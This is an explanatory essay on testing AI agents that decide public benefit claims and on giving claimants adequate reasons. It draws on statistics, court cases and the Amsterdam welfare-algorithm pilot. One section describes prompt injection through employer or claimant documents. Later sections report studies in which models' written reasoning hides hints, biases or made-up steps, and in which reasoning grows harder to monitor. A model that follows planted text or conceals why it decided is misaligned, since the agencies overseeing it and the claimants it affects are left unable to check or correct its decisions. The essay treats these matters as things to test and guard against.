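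Ho and colleagues offer this as a model for AI, partly because the IRS also tested software. In 1989 it tried a program that led phone staff through the questions to ask callers. Accuracy seemed to improve by 21%, but the auditors found that the IRS hadn't checked whether staff had used the program properly, or at all. The White House budget office refused further money until the IRS tested the program again.

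### How often staff get it wrong

The people an agent would replace make many mistakes too. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025) puts the national "case and procedural error rate", the share of denials that states decided wrongly or without adequate notice, at 43.81% for fiscal 2024. State rates ran from 7.07% in South Dakota to 82.30% in Georgia, and Michigan's was 49.83%. A correct denial still counts as an error if the notice was defective, so the rate is not the share of refused people who were eligible. The separate payment error rate represented $10.1 billion in fiscal 2025, according to USDA (2026).

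A vendor could truthfully say that its agent does better than the staff even if the agent mishandles a third of refusals. So before seeing any results, the agency should require the agent to do better than the staff and to keep its rate of wrongful refusals below a fixed ceiling. The agency should also count wrong decisions and bad notices separately, because rewording a notice doesn't correct a wrong decision.

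### Building the test

Published results for language models vary a lot with the model and the task, so an agency can't rely on them instead of testing its own agent. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) compared eight models with a rules program on whether applicants met the requirements for British citizenship. On the English-language requirement, which applicants can satisfy in several ways, the leading models scored 100%, while GPT-5-nano, a small, cheap model, scored 48.8%. If a contractor switches to a cheaper model, the state should treat the result as a new agent and test it again.

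LaborBench, a test built by Hariri and Ho, covers unemployment law across the states. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) reports that the leading models in the original study all scored below 70% on F1, a measure that falls when a model gives wrong answers and when it misses right ones. Models have improved a great deal since then, and surveying many states' statutes is a different job from deciding one claim. Neither study shows how the agent in Pruitt's state reads an employer's letter.

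Pruitt's state should test the agent on a random sample of the agency's old files, but it should not treat the old decisions as the correct answers. Wisconsin compared its tool's predictions with what staff had decided, so a tool that copied the staff's mistakes would have scored well. The state should instead remove the outcomes and give each file to two experienced adjudicators who have no connection with the vendor or the project. A third can settle their disagreements. The state should record how often the first two disagree, because there may be no single right answer in those cases. It should also withhold the files from the vendor, which could otherwise tune the agent to them.

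Appeals are a cheaper source of test cases. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) used 50 contested food assistance cases from California's public registry of appeal decisions, chosen to cover income, residency, citizenship, resources and student status. Each case comes with a ruling, but people who appeal aren't typical, and those who gave up don't appear. Appealed cases are a good supplement for testing rules that rarely apply, as long as the state reports those results separately.

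To set a human baseline, ordinary staff should decide the same files under normal working conditions. If the agent will only advise, some staff should decide with its advice, because people and software together can do better or worse than either alone. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) cites a randomized trial in which accurate chatbots helped caseworkers with factual questions. In Connecticut, decisions took longer on average when a bot prepared food assistance renewals. Officials thought this was because poorly trained workers hadn't trusted the bot and had redone its work.

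The state then needs separate error rates for wrongful refusals and wrongful grants. Suppose two agents each get 40 of 1,000 files wrong. The first wrongly refuses 5 people and wrongly grants 35 claims, while the second wrongly refuses 35 people and wrongly grants 5 claims. They are equally accurate overall, but the second turns away seven times as many eligible people.

Wrongful refusals can also fall mostly on one group, such as people who write in a second language. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) examined whether models' answers depend on how the user writes, including answers about eligibility for 50 US government benefits. A state can run a similar test by rewriting a claimant's statement in several styles without changing the facts, so that any difference in the results comes from the style.

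### Repeated runs, missing facts and planted text

An agent may decide the same file differently when it is run again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) measured this by asking three models the same 500 legal questions several times in identical words. The models gave differing answers on 10.6%, 43.0% and 50.4% of the questions. Those models are now old, but testers can easily copy the method by running each file ten times and recording how often the most common result comes up. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers from the same model found no unsound analysis, so many of the unstable questions may have been close. This suggests the measure is also useful after testing, since an agent whose repeat runs disagree can pass the file to a person.

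Small changes in wording can also change a model's answer. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) asked 15 models about the ordinary meaning of words in 138 scenarios, phrasing the question nine ways. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, rephrasing the question produced both possible answers. The agency should therefore vary its own instructions to the agent during testing, then freeze the version it tested.

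An agent can give the same wrong answer every time, so repeat runs are useful only when compared with the experts' answers. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested models on reading contracts and reported two sets of results. In the first, 24 of 30 items were counted as consistent, but three of those had the same wrong answer every time. In the second, 25 were counted as consistent, and four of those had the same wrong answer every time. Robodebt's income averaging was also perfectly consistent, yet it produced incorrect debts.

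Real files are often incomplete. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a study of AI adjudication that draws on Colorado's guide for unemployment staff, gives the usual reasons: claimants don't know which facts matter, employers state conclusions without details, and the two accounts conflict. Colorado's guide specifies which facts staff must establish for each rule and when they should ask for more. A test can apply the same requirements to the agent. Testers can remove the page that the decision depends on from a complete file, then see whether the agent asks for the missing information or decides anyway. The scoring needs three possible results (grant, refuse, ask). Some test files should be complete, to catch an agent that always asks. Such an agent would never wrongly refuse anyone, but it would leave people waiting for money they need.

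The agent also reads documents from people with a stake in the outcome. A document can contain text that the agent follows as an instruction instead of treating as evidence, which is called prompt injection. To test for it, the agency's security staff can add harmless text of this kind to copies of the test files and compare the results with the originals'. The result shouldn't change, and the agent should alert a person. The altered files should include employers' letters as well as claimants' papers, because an employer's unemployment taxes can go up when former workers collect benefits. The agency shouldn't treat such text as proof that the claimant is dishonest, since someone else may have written the document.

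### How many test cases are enough

Suppose the agent makes no mistakes in the test. The agency still can't claim an error rate of zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of getting *n* randomly chosen cases all right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask which error rate would bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the agent handles *n* test cases without an error, the agency can say with 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is the rule of three. The agency needs 30 error-free cases to claim an error rate under 10%, 300 for under 1%, and 3,000 for under 0.1%. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3, and the approximation works when the error rate is small.

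Before signing its contract with Google, Nevada said it had run "dozens of tests" on transcripts of appeal hearings. Even four dozen perfect tests would have supported only a claim that the error rate was below about 6%. Each error found increases the number of cases needed. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1% takes about 475 cases with one error in the sample and about 630 with two.

These numbers apply separately to each claim the agency wants to make. To claim that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1% of eligible people, it needs 300 cases in which the experts would have paid. If only 20 of those claimants wrote in Spanish, a perfect score supports a limit of only about 15% for Spanish speakers. Running one file ten times still counts as one case. The rule also doesn't work for planted text, because someone trying to steer the agent will look for a method that succeeds rather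 than pick one at random.

Three hundred files is a manageable workload for an agency that decides 100,000 claims a year. If all the claimants were eligible, wrongly refusing 1% of them would affect 1,000 people.

### Why most fraud flags can be wrong

In fraud detection, even an accurately measured error rate can be misleading. Suppose 100,000 people file claims and 2% are fraudulent. An agent catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. It therefore flags 1,800 of the 2,000 fraudulent claims and 4,900 of the 98,000 honest ones. Of the 6,700 people flagged, only about 27% filed fraudulent claims.

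The general formula is:

share of flags that are correct = (fraud rate × detection rate) ÷ [(fraud rate × detection rate) + (honest share × false positive rate)]

What drives the result is the base rate, the share of the population that really has the trait in question. Here is the same agent with different base rates:

| Share of claims that are fraudulent | Correct flags per 100,000 claims | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
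| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 95% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 4,975 | 8% |

If half the files in a vendor's test set are fraudulent, the vendor can accurately report that 95% of its product's flags were correct. But if only 2% of the agency's real claims are fraudulent, the same product will be wrong about most of the people it flags. For nine out of ten of those flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%.

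Ho and colleagues describe how, during the pandemic, California stopped payment on 1.1 million unemployment claims that a contractor's software had marked as potentially fraudulent. About 600,000 of them turned out to be legitimate. Before using any fraud tool, an agency should estimate what share of flags will be correct at its own base rate of fraud. If that share is 27%, a flag may justify reviewing the file again, but not stopping someone's payments.

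### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of this and still dropped its tool, Smart Check, which was a risk-scoring model for welfare applications rather than an agent. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find more of the applications with real problems, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Applications with high scores went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

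Amsterdam first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for anyone, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* found that the model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city had also measured its caseworkers, who had the opposite bias and wrongly flagged more women and more Dutch nationals.

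To correct the model, the city reweighted the past cases used in training. Among those that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to cases of people with non-Western nationalities and more to cases of people with Western ones. The gap nearly disappeared in the test data. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the tool in the Algorithm Register, described the tool as fairer than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and better than staff at choosing which cases to investigate.

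In mid-2023, the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It led to more investigations, not fewer, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding applications with problems. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than foreigners. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consultants Deloitte.

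The base rate probably explains the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the score needed to trigger an investigation was too low for the real population, which the city could easily have fixed. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though some of it may have been chance, since there were only 1,600 applications to divide among groups.

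Amsterdam also had to choose a measure of fairness, and it wanted the model to wrongly flag the same share of each group. By that measure, the first version was biased against non-Dutch applicants, wrongly flagging 17.68% of them and 13.70% of Dutch applicants. But flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong (39.60% of them, against 33.33% for non-Dutch applicants). Both results hold because the model flagged 53.04% of non-Dutch applicants and only 34.58% of Dutch ones. When groups actually differ in how often their applications have problems, reducing the gap on one of these measures tends to widen it on another. An agency should choose its measure before it sees the results and explain the choice to the people it will affect.

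Some of those people had opposed Smart Check from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients, told the city in 2022 to give up the experiment. It wrote that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, said the city had used every tool that the responsible-AI community recommends and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. A test measures how well the city scores applicants, so it can't settle whether the city should score them at all.

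The pilot's manager wanted another year to improve the model, but the city went back to using its caseworkers. The city had measured their bias against women and Dutch nationals but had not corrected it. It promised a report on that bias but has postponed publication several times.

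## Telling the person what was decided and why

An agency can test its agent carefully and still refuse some eligible people. Those people have to spot the mistake themselves, usually from the agency's letter alone. Joan Pruitt's letter, which uses the phrase "voluntary quit", is accurate but gives her no sign that the agency should have decided in her favor.

American courts decided what a decision notice must contain long before agencies used AI. *Goldberg* required enough detail for the recipient to dispute both the facts and how the agency applied the law to them. Federal Medicaid rules require the notice itself to give reasons. In *Barnes v. Healy* (1992), a federal appeals court held that the notice must include at least a brief statement of the facts behind the decision, not just a general explanation or a conclusion. The recipient must also be able to understand the notice. *Recommendations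 for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) cites a ruling that called for terms "comprehensible to the claimant". It also recommends that agencies disclose that an automated process was involved and explain what a person must present to contest the result.

### Idaho's unexplained budgets

*K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in 2012, applied these rules to software. Idaho's Medicaid program pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities live at home or in the community instead of in institutions. Each year an assessor visits, records the person's needs on a six-page form and types the answers into software that sets a spending limit. The software starts from a fixed sum and adjusts it for each answer. For one woman, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age, added $8,881.87 for her living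 situation and made further adjustments. It then generated the notice automatically.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2012) reproduces that notice. It contained the person's total budget, a statement that a tool "uses a formula" to calculate it, and an attached spreadsheet. It had no space to explain why a budget had fallen. The state argued that people could work out the reason by comparing the spreadsheet with last year's. Judge B. Lynn Winmill tried this for a woman known as K.S., whose budget had dropped from $42,887.07 to $34,218.66. Her needs seemed not to have changed, and he couldn't find the cause of the cut.

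The cover sheet was also hard to follow. When a calculated budget differed from last year's by more than 25%, the program used an upper or lower figure instead, presumably to limit sudden changes. But in the state's example, someone who had received $32,000 and whose new budget came out at $40,800 would get $24,000, a 25% cut instead of a 28% rise.

Winmill rejected the notice. A lawful one had to summarize any changes in the person's circumstances that affected the budget, and any changes in the system, including the formula. With agents too, if a new version of the model produces a less generous decision from the same file, the person needs to know that the cause was a change in the software, not in their circumstances.

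The state objected that explanations would require two more analysts, at $131,600 a year, and perhaps a new database costing millions. The analysts would have cost about $37 per participant, while K.S. had lost more than $8,600. A former assessor testified that listing and explaining the changed answers would take 30 minutes or less.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order that stopped the state from cutting budgets without adequate notice. The following year Winmill rejected the state's third attempt at a notice because one checkbox let assessors say they had "observed or verified" an improvement without explaining how they had verified it. If an assessor had relied on a relative's remark, the participant would never learn of it and couldn't dispute it. Winmill suggested separate boxes for "observed" and "verified", with a mandatory explanation for anything verified.

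### Trade secrets and bad data

Idaho had at first refused to reveal its formula. The state called the reasons for the cuts "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page from the ACLU of Idaho, which represented the participants. The Associated Press (2016) reported that the state then offered to share the information with people if they promised to keep it confidential, but they refused. The state eventually disclosed its formulas under a court order.

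Once the participants' experts could see how the state had built the tool, they found problems that no letter would have revealed. The court's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes them. The state started with 3,512 past records but could use only 733. It discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and many others had unknown ID numbers or missing payments. One record gave a participant's budget as $24 million. The state argued that the remaining sample was still large enough, but Winmill thought so many known errors suggested there were others the state hadn't found.

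The state estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of participants too little, but it had never checked how many people were actually affected. Officials had raised 62% of the budgets they reviewed by hand. The people who asked for a review probably had the worst budgets, so 62% isn't the tool's overall error rate, but it is still alarming. Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it deprived people of benefits arbitrarily, which violated due process. The state had 90 days to submit plans for improving the tool and testing it regularly.

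It also had to disclose the copyrighted 20-page booklet that assessors used to rate what a person could do. A few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. Participants had been allowed to look at the booklet but not to copy it or use it at a hearing, so they had no way to prove a scoring error. The publisher feared losing sales, but Winmill ruled that the risk of error outweighed this and that a court could limit the harm by restricting who saw the relevant pages.

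The state settled and chose a replacement assessment, but its publisher refused to let participants see the manual. Another federal judge held that withholding it throughout the process "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher stopped working with Idaho, and the state had to start again. The court's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found the state in contempt in March 2025 for missing a June 2022 deadline. The state still had no new tool. Winmill didn't blame the state for choosing that assessment, because nobody involved had thought to ask whether the manual was public. An agency buying an agent can ask whether its manual is public before signing the contract. Landau and colleagues would have the contract bar vendors from using trade secrecy to frustrate a challenge.

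### Arkansas and notice to the public

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In January 2016 the state gave the job to an algorithm that sorted people into groups. Ethel Jacobs sued through her son. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on her claims of inadequate notice and issued a permanent injunction. The judge refused to block the assessment tool or the program in general, so the algorithm stayed in use.

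Seven other recipients instead challenged, in state court, how the state had adopted the algorithm. They said it had cut care by an average of 43%, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 a judge agreed that the state hadn't given the public adequate notice and banned the algorithm until the state properly adopted a rule, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The state issued an emergency rule and kept using the algorithm. The judge held the state in contempt, but the state's supreme court reversed that finding five to two, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

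Public notice gives people a chance to object before anyone loses care. But a legal victory over the lack of public notice may not last, since the agency can announce the same formula properly and keep using it. Recipients also need individual notice, because public notice doesn't tell them why they lost hours of care. That explanation can be hard to provide, and in Arkansas even the agency had trouble explaining the algorithm.

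### Secret scores in Houston, Tennessee's errors and the *Loomis* exception

Houston's school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software estimated each teacher's contribution to pupils' test results, and SAS kept the code secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The district couldn't promptly correct a mistake either, since recalculating one teacher's score might change everyone else's. The judge didn't require SAS to publish its code, reasoning that a court can instead strike down a policy of basing dismissals on a secret that makes fair procedure impossible. The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers over scores they couldn't verify.

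Tennessee decided who qualified for Medicaid using a system that Deloitte and other contractors had built for more than $400 million. The system sometimes made basic errors, failing to load the right data or putting people in the wrong household. In *A.M.C. v. Smith* (2024), a federal judge ruled that the state had violated Medicaid law, due process and disability law, and wrote that getting coverage shouldn't require "luck, perseverance, and zealous lawyering". A letter telling someone that their household earns too much won't show that the system got their household wrong unless it also lists the people the system counted.

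Wisconsin's Supreme Court was more tolerant of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a risk score from COMPAS, whose developer kept secret how it weighted its factors. The court ruled that judges could consider the score but not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required reports containing the score to carry warnings, including that the method was secret, that it predicted the behavior of groups, and that some studies had raised concerns about racial bias.

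The court's two main reasons were that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the sentence. Checking them is a safeguard, since many errors are in the data, but without the weights Loomis couldn't tell which answers mattered. The second reason distinguishes his case from Idaho's, where the software's figure was the budget. It's also the weaker reason, because nobody can easily tell how much a number influenced a judge who had seen it. A man facing prison was entitled to less disclosure than someone disputing a home-care budget, which is odd.

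An agency that calls its agent advisory will probably cite *Loomis*. The argument should fail if officials routinely adopt what the agent recommends.

### The European right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not qualify. The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

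A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed material to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law can't give trade secrets automatic priority. This seems better than Idaho's offer of confidentiality because someone other than the agency or its vendor decides what to withhold.

That right applies to solely automated decisions, although the EU Court of Justice interpreted that category broadly in *SCHUFA*. Article 86 of the AI Act goes further by covering decisions that an organization makes based on output from a listed high-risk system, even if an official signs them. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person believes harm their health, safety or fundamental rights, the organization must clearly explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't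 already provide a right to this explanation, and it may have little practical effect until the other high-risk rules apply in December 2027.

None of the seven practices in M-25-21, the US federal policy on agencies' use of AI, requires an agency to give a person reasons for a decision, so people must rely on due process and the rules of each program.

### Which explanations reveal an error

An agency can explain a decision by stating the rule it applied, listing the facts it relied on and their sources, or naming a change that would have altered the result. Researchers call the last kind a counterfactual explanation. Counterfactuals are popular for opaque models because a program can find them by altering the person's data until the result changes, without anyone having to understand the model. A counterfactual such as "You would have got the loan if you earned $5,000 more" is easy to understand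 and gives the applicant a goal.

But that's advice for the next application, which Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish from help in contesting the last decision. A person planning to reapply assumes the decision was right, while a person contesting it suspects a mistake that the institution may not want them to find.

In one example, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records wrongly show that her debts are too high for her income. If the bank tells her the limit, she can calculate that she is already below it. But several different changes might have led the bank to approve the mortgage. The bank could truthfully tell her that a larger deposit would have been enough, and she might then spend a year saving money she doesn't need. If the bank showed her its record of her income and debts, she could see the error immediately.

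Sending more counterfactuals doesn't easily solve this. Ten yes-or-no facts can be changed in 1,023 combinations, and an institution that chooses which to disclose can choose the harmless ones. Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a caseworker's help. This would help someone with a specific suspicion, but it costs money, and too many questions could reveal private data or let someone reconstruct the model.

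Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove a related limit on what explanations can show. Suppose an explanation shows that asking for a larger loan would improve an applicant's chances. That seems absurd, but even if it is, it proves only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's figures. Most models are wrong somewhere, and the decision to refuse this applicant may still be correct.

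They propose three better kinds of evidence: incorrect data about the person, relevant facts that the model never considered, and disagreement among equally good models. The last rests on a simple calculation. Suppose developers train 100 models that are equally well supported by the data, and 70 would refuse a person while 30 would grant the claim. If refusal is correct, 30 models are wrong; if granting is correct, 70 are wrong. Either way, the chance that a randomly chosen model gets this person wrong is at least 30%:

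chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share that grant, share that refuse)

Freiesleben and colleagues think such a disagreement can justify reversing a decision. That seems too strong, because a disagreement doesn't show which side is right. Huang and Grote separate evidence that should trigger a review from evidence that should overturn the result, and a disagreement fits better in the first group. An agency could similarly tell claimants when repeated runs of its agent disagreed.

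Both papers are mainly about statistical predictions, which have no legal rule behind them. Pruitt's case is easier because a legal rule applies. Her agency could still choose a useless counterfactual, such as "You would have qualified if you had not quit." If it wrote "You would have qualified if you had reported unsafe conditions," she would know at once that something was wrong, because she had reported them twice. The *Dun & Bradstreet* suggestion is therefore risky if agencies treat any true counterfactual as enough. People in the EU can also request the data an organization holds about them, but they have to know to ask.

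### Two notices for Joan Pruitt

Here is the kind of notice that many agencies might send:

> We have denied your claim for unemployment benefits because you quit your job voluntarily. We made this decision under state law, using the information in your file. You may appeal within 30 days.

An adequate notice of the same wrong decision could read:

> We have refused the unemployment claim you filed on March 9. If we had approved it, you would have received about $400 a week. State law allows benefits for someone who quits only if they had good cause. Unsafe working conditions count as good cause if you reported them to your employer before you left. We enclose the rule we used and the date it took effect. Your employer wrote on page 1 of the enclosed two-page letter that you "resigned without notice". We found no evidence that you had reported unsafe conditions. We did not ask you why you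 left. Your wage records show $10,200, $10,400, $10,400 and $10,200 for the four quarters we count, under the names Joan Hale and Joan Pruitt. You earned enough to qualify. We would change this decision if you showed that you had reported unsafe conditions before you quit. You can send messages or other documents, name a witness, or tell us in your own words what happened. An AI agent read your file and refused your claim. No member of staff checked its decision. If you disagree, you can ask for a hearing by calling or writing to us by April 9. You can see your whole file for free.

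The longer notice states the rule, the facts with their sources, and a change that would matter. It lets Pruitt find most of the mistakes an agent could have made with her claim:

| Possible mistake | Short notice | Longer notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent missed page two of the letter | Hidden | She can read page two herself |
| The agent overlooked the good-cause exception | Hidden | She can compare the rule with the reason given |
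| A quarter of her wages is missing | Hidden | She can check each quarter against her pay stubs |
| The agent used an old version of the rule | Hidden | An adviser can check the date |
| The stated reason didn't produce the result | Hidden | Still hidden |
| The letter went to an old address | She never sees it | She never sees it |

The case management system should attach the employer's letter automatically, because an agent that skipped page two can't summarize that page and might not enclose it. In Idaho, both sides agreed that notices didn't have to include the evidence, so attaching the letter goes beyond what either side demanded. But doing so takes very little effort, and in Pruitt's case it reveals the mistake.

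Writing the longer notice might also have prevented the refusal. An official who read the sentence "We did not ask you why you left" would have had good reason to call her before sending the notice.

A dishonest claimant could use the notice to invent a complaint about safety, though the exception is already public law and the agency can ask the employer about the complaint. Length is a more serious problem. A service coordinator in Idaho testified that most of her clients couldn't read the state's notice at all. An agency should put the result and how to challenge it where people will see them, and offer to explain the rest by phone.

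### Could AI write better reasons?

In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) argues that AI could make government easier to understand. Agencies make complicated decisions that courts and the public struggle to follow, and the procedures meant to keep agencies accountable have added to the complexity. AI could translate technical material into plain language, identify the assumptions behind a decision and let outsiders question a huge record cheaply.

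Caputo focuses mostly on how courts, Congress and the public oversee agencies, but the argument may be even stronger for letters to individuals. Idaho claimed it couldn't afford to explain its budgets. An agent that has already read the file can draft an explanation in English or Spanish at very little cost. Under *Mathews*, a cheaper safeguard is harder for an agency to refuse, so courts could reasonably start to expect better notices.

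A model can write a convincing reason that isn't the one that produced the result. A clear, friendly letter makes even an unintended mistake more persuasive. The agency can reduce this risk by taking the rule, the wage figures and the documents directly from its records, and using the model only to explain them in plain words.

An agency can also test the notice before using it. Landau and colleagues recommend testing the means of contesting a decision on realistic cases before deployment. Pruitt's state could give some former claimants a file with a deliberate mistake, send half of them the short notice and half the longer one, and count how many in each group find the mistake.

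## Keeping a record of how the agent reached its result

Even a detailed notice can give a reason that had little to do with the refusal, and Pruitt would have no way to tell. If her state asked the agent why it refused her claim, it would get a fluent answer within seconds, but the model would be writing that answer after the decision. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research and advocacy group, points out that nobody can guarantee the answer gives the reason the model used.

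Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This is better evidence of how the agent reached its result than an explanation written afterward, because text written before the result could have influenced it. But the reasoning may not be faithful, meaning that it may not reflect what produced the output. Researchers have tested for this since at least 2023 and have often found the reasoning unfaithful.

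### Planted hints and missing reasons

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice prompts in which the right answer to every example question was in the same position, such as B. The models often chose B when it was wrong and wrote detailed justifications for it. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks, and the explanations never mentioned the pattern.

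In a 2025 study, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answer to questions given to models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers traced a model's internal computation on a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote what looked like an ordinary derivation, but it had worked backwards from 4 and made up a step to get there. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints.

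Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran similar hint tests on 12 newer open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 41,832 runs in total. Depending on the model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint for 39.7% to 89.9% of the answers that the hint influenced. A keyword count found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. An agency that saves only the final answer would therefore lose most of these acknowledgments.

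An agent gets much of its information from searches and files rather than from a user's message, and its written reasoning seems to reveal less about how that information affects its answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models the same text about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call (a request the model sends to another program). When answers followed the preference, every model's reasoning was less likely to record a decision to do so if the text came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The questions were matters of opinion and the researchers scripted the tool calls, so the exact figures may not carry over to benefit claims. But a fact that an agent finds in a database could easily influence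 its decision without its reasoning recording that influence.

Decisions about people show the same problem. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions by changing one detail at a time. Across 2,500 loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence identified them as members of a minority religion. When that sentence changed the decision, the model cited religion in only 12.4% of its responses. In one pair of otherwise identical applications, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as grounds for rejection in one and as an acceptable risk in the other.

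Most of an agent's stated reasoning may also be unnecessary to its result. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) removed one sentence at a time from the reasoning of 16 models, on tasks such as school mathematics. In the general-purpose models, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary. The share was higher in some models trained specifically to reason.

There is evidence on the other side. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate the problem. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, instead asked whether a model's explanation helps someone predict what it will do in a similar case. They measured how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

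gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If predictions are 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% accurate with it, the explanation removes 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 11% and 37%. Models' own explanations helped more than explanations written by other models. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the second case wrong.

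An agency should keep the agent's explanations because they contain real information. They can give an investigator a lead, but they are poor proof of why one person lost a benefit.

Better models won't necessarily fix this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning substantially harder to monitor than earlier models' reasoning, and that it can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Anthropic still finds unfaithful reasoning in its tests, though less of it in more powerful models. None of the three leading developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so an agency can't look up how faithful a model's reasoning is when buying it.

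### The reasons a court will accept

American courts have long distrusted reasons that an agency gives only after it has acted. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1943) held that courts can uphold an agency's order only on the grounds on which the agency acted, and that the record must disclose those grounds. Courts hold agencies to a stricter rule than other institutions. *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* notes that an appeals court may uphold a lower court's judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons.

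The rule mattered in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020), a case about the government's attempt to end a program protecting some immigrants from deportation. Nine months after the original decision, a new secretary offered further reasons. The Court refused to consider most of them because they bore little relation to the first ones. An agency may explain its original reasoning more fully or make a new decision, but it may not defend the old decision with new reasons.

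An agency can lose a case about one person because records are missing. In a ruling that FindLaw reproduces, a woman named Trongone had given the Internal Revenue Service information about other taxpayers. The agency said her information couldn't have helped because it had set much of that information aside as tainted. But the record it gave the court contained almost nothing about five of the tax years at issue, and the appeals court reversed the decision for those years.

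If Pruitt's state asked its agent in June why it had refused her claim in March, the answer would be this kind of late reason. *Chenery* binds federal agencies, so her state's courts might apply a different rule. A referee who hears her appeal can also usually take new evidence and decide the claim afresh. Still, the state would find it hard to defend the March decision without a record made in March.

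*Chenery Unmasked* argues that the ban on later reasons shouldn't be absolute, since relying on them is sometimes sensible. For instance, reopening a refusal just because the agent gave the wrong reason may seem pointless if the claimant plainly earned too little. But the agency can issue a new decision with the correct reason, which gives the claimant a chance to answer it.

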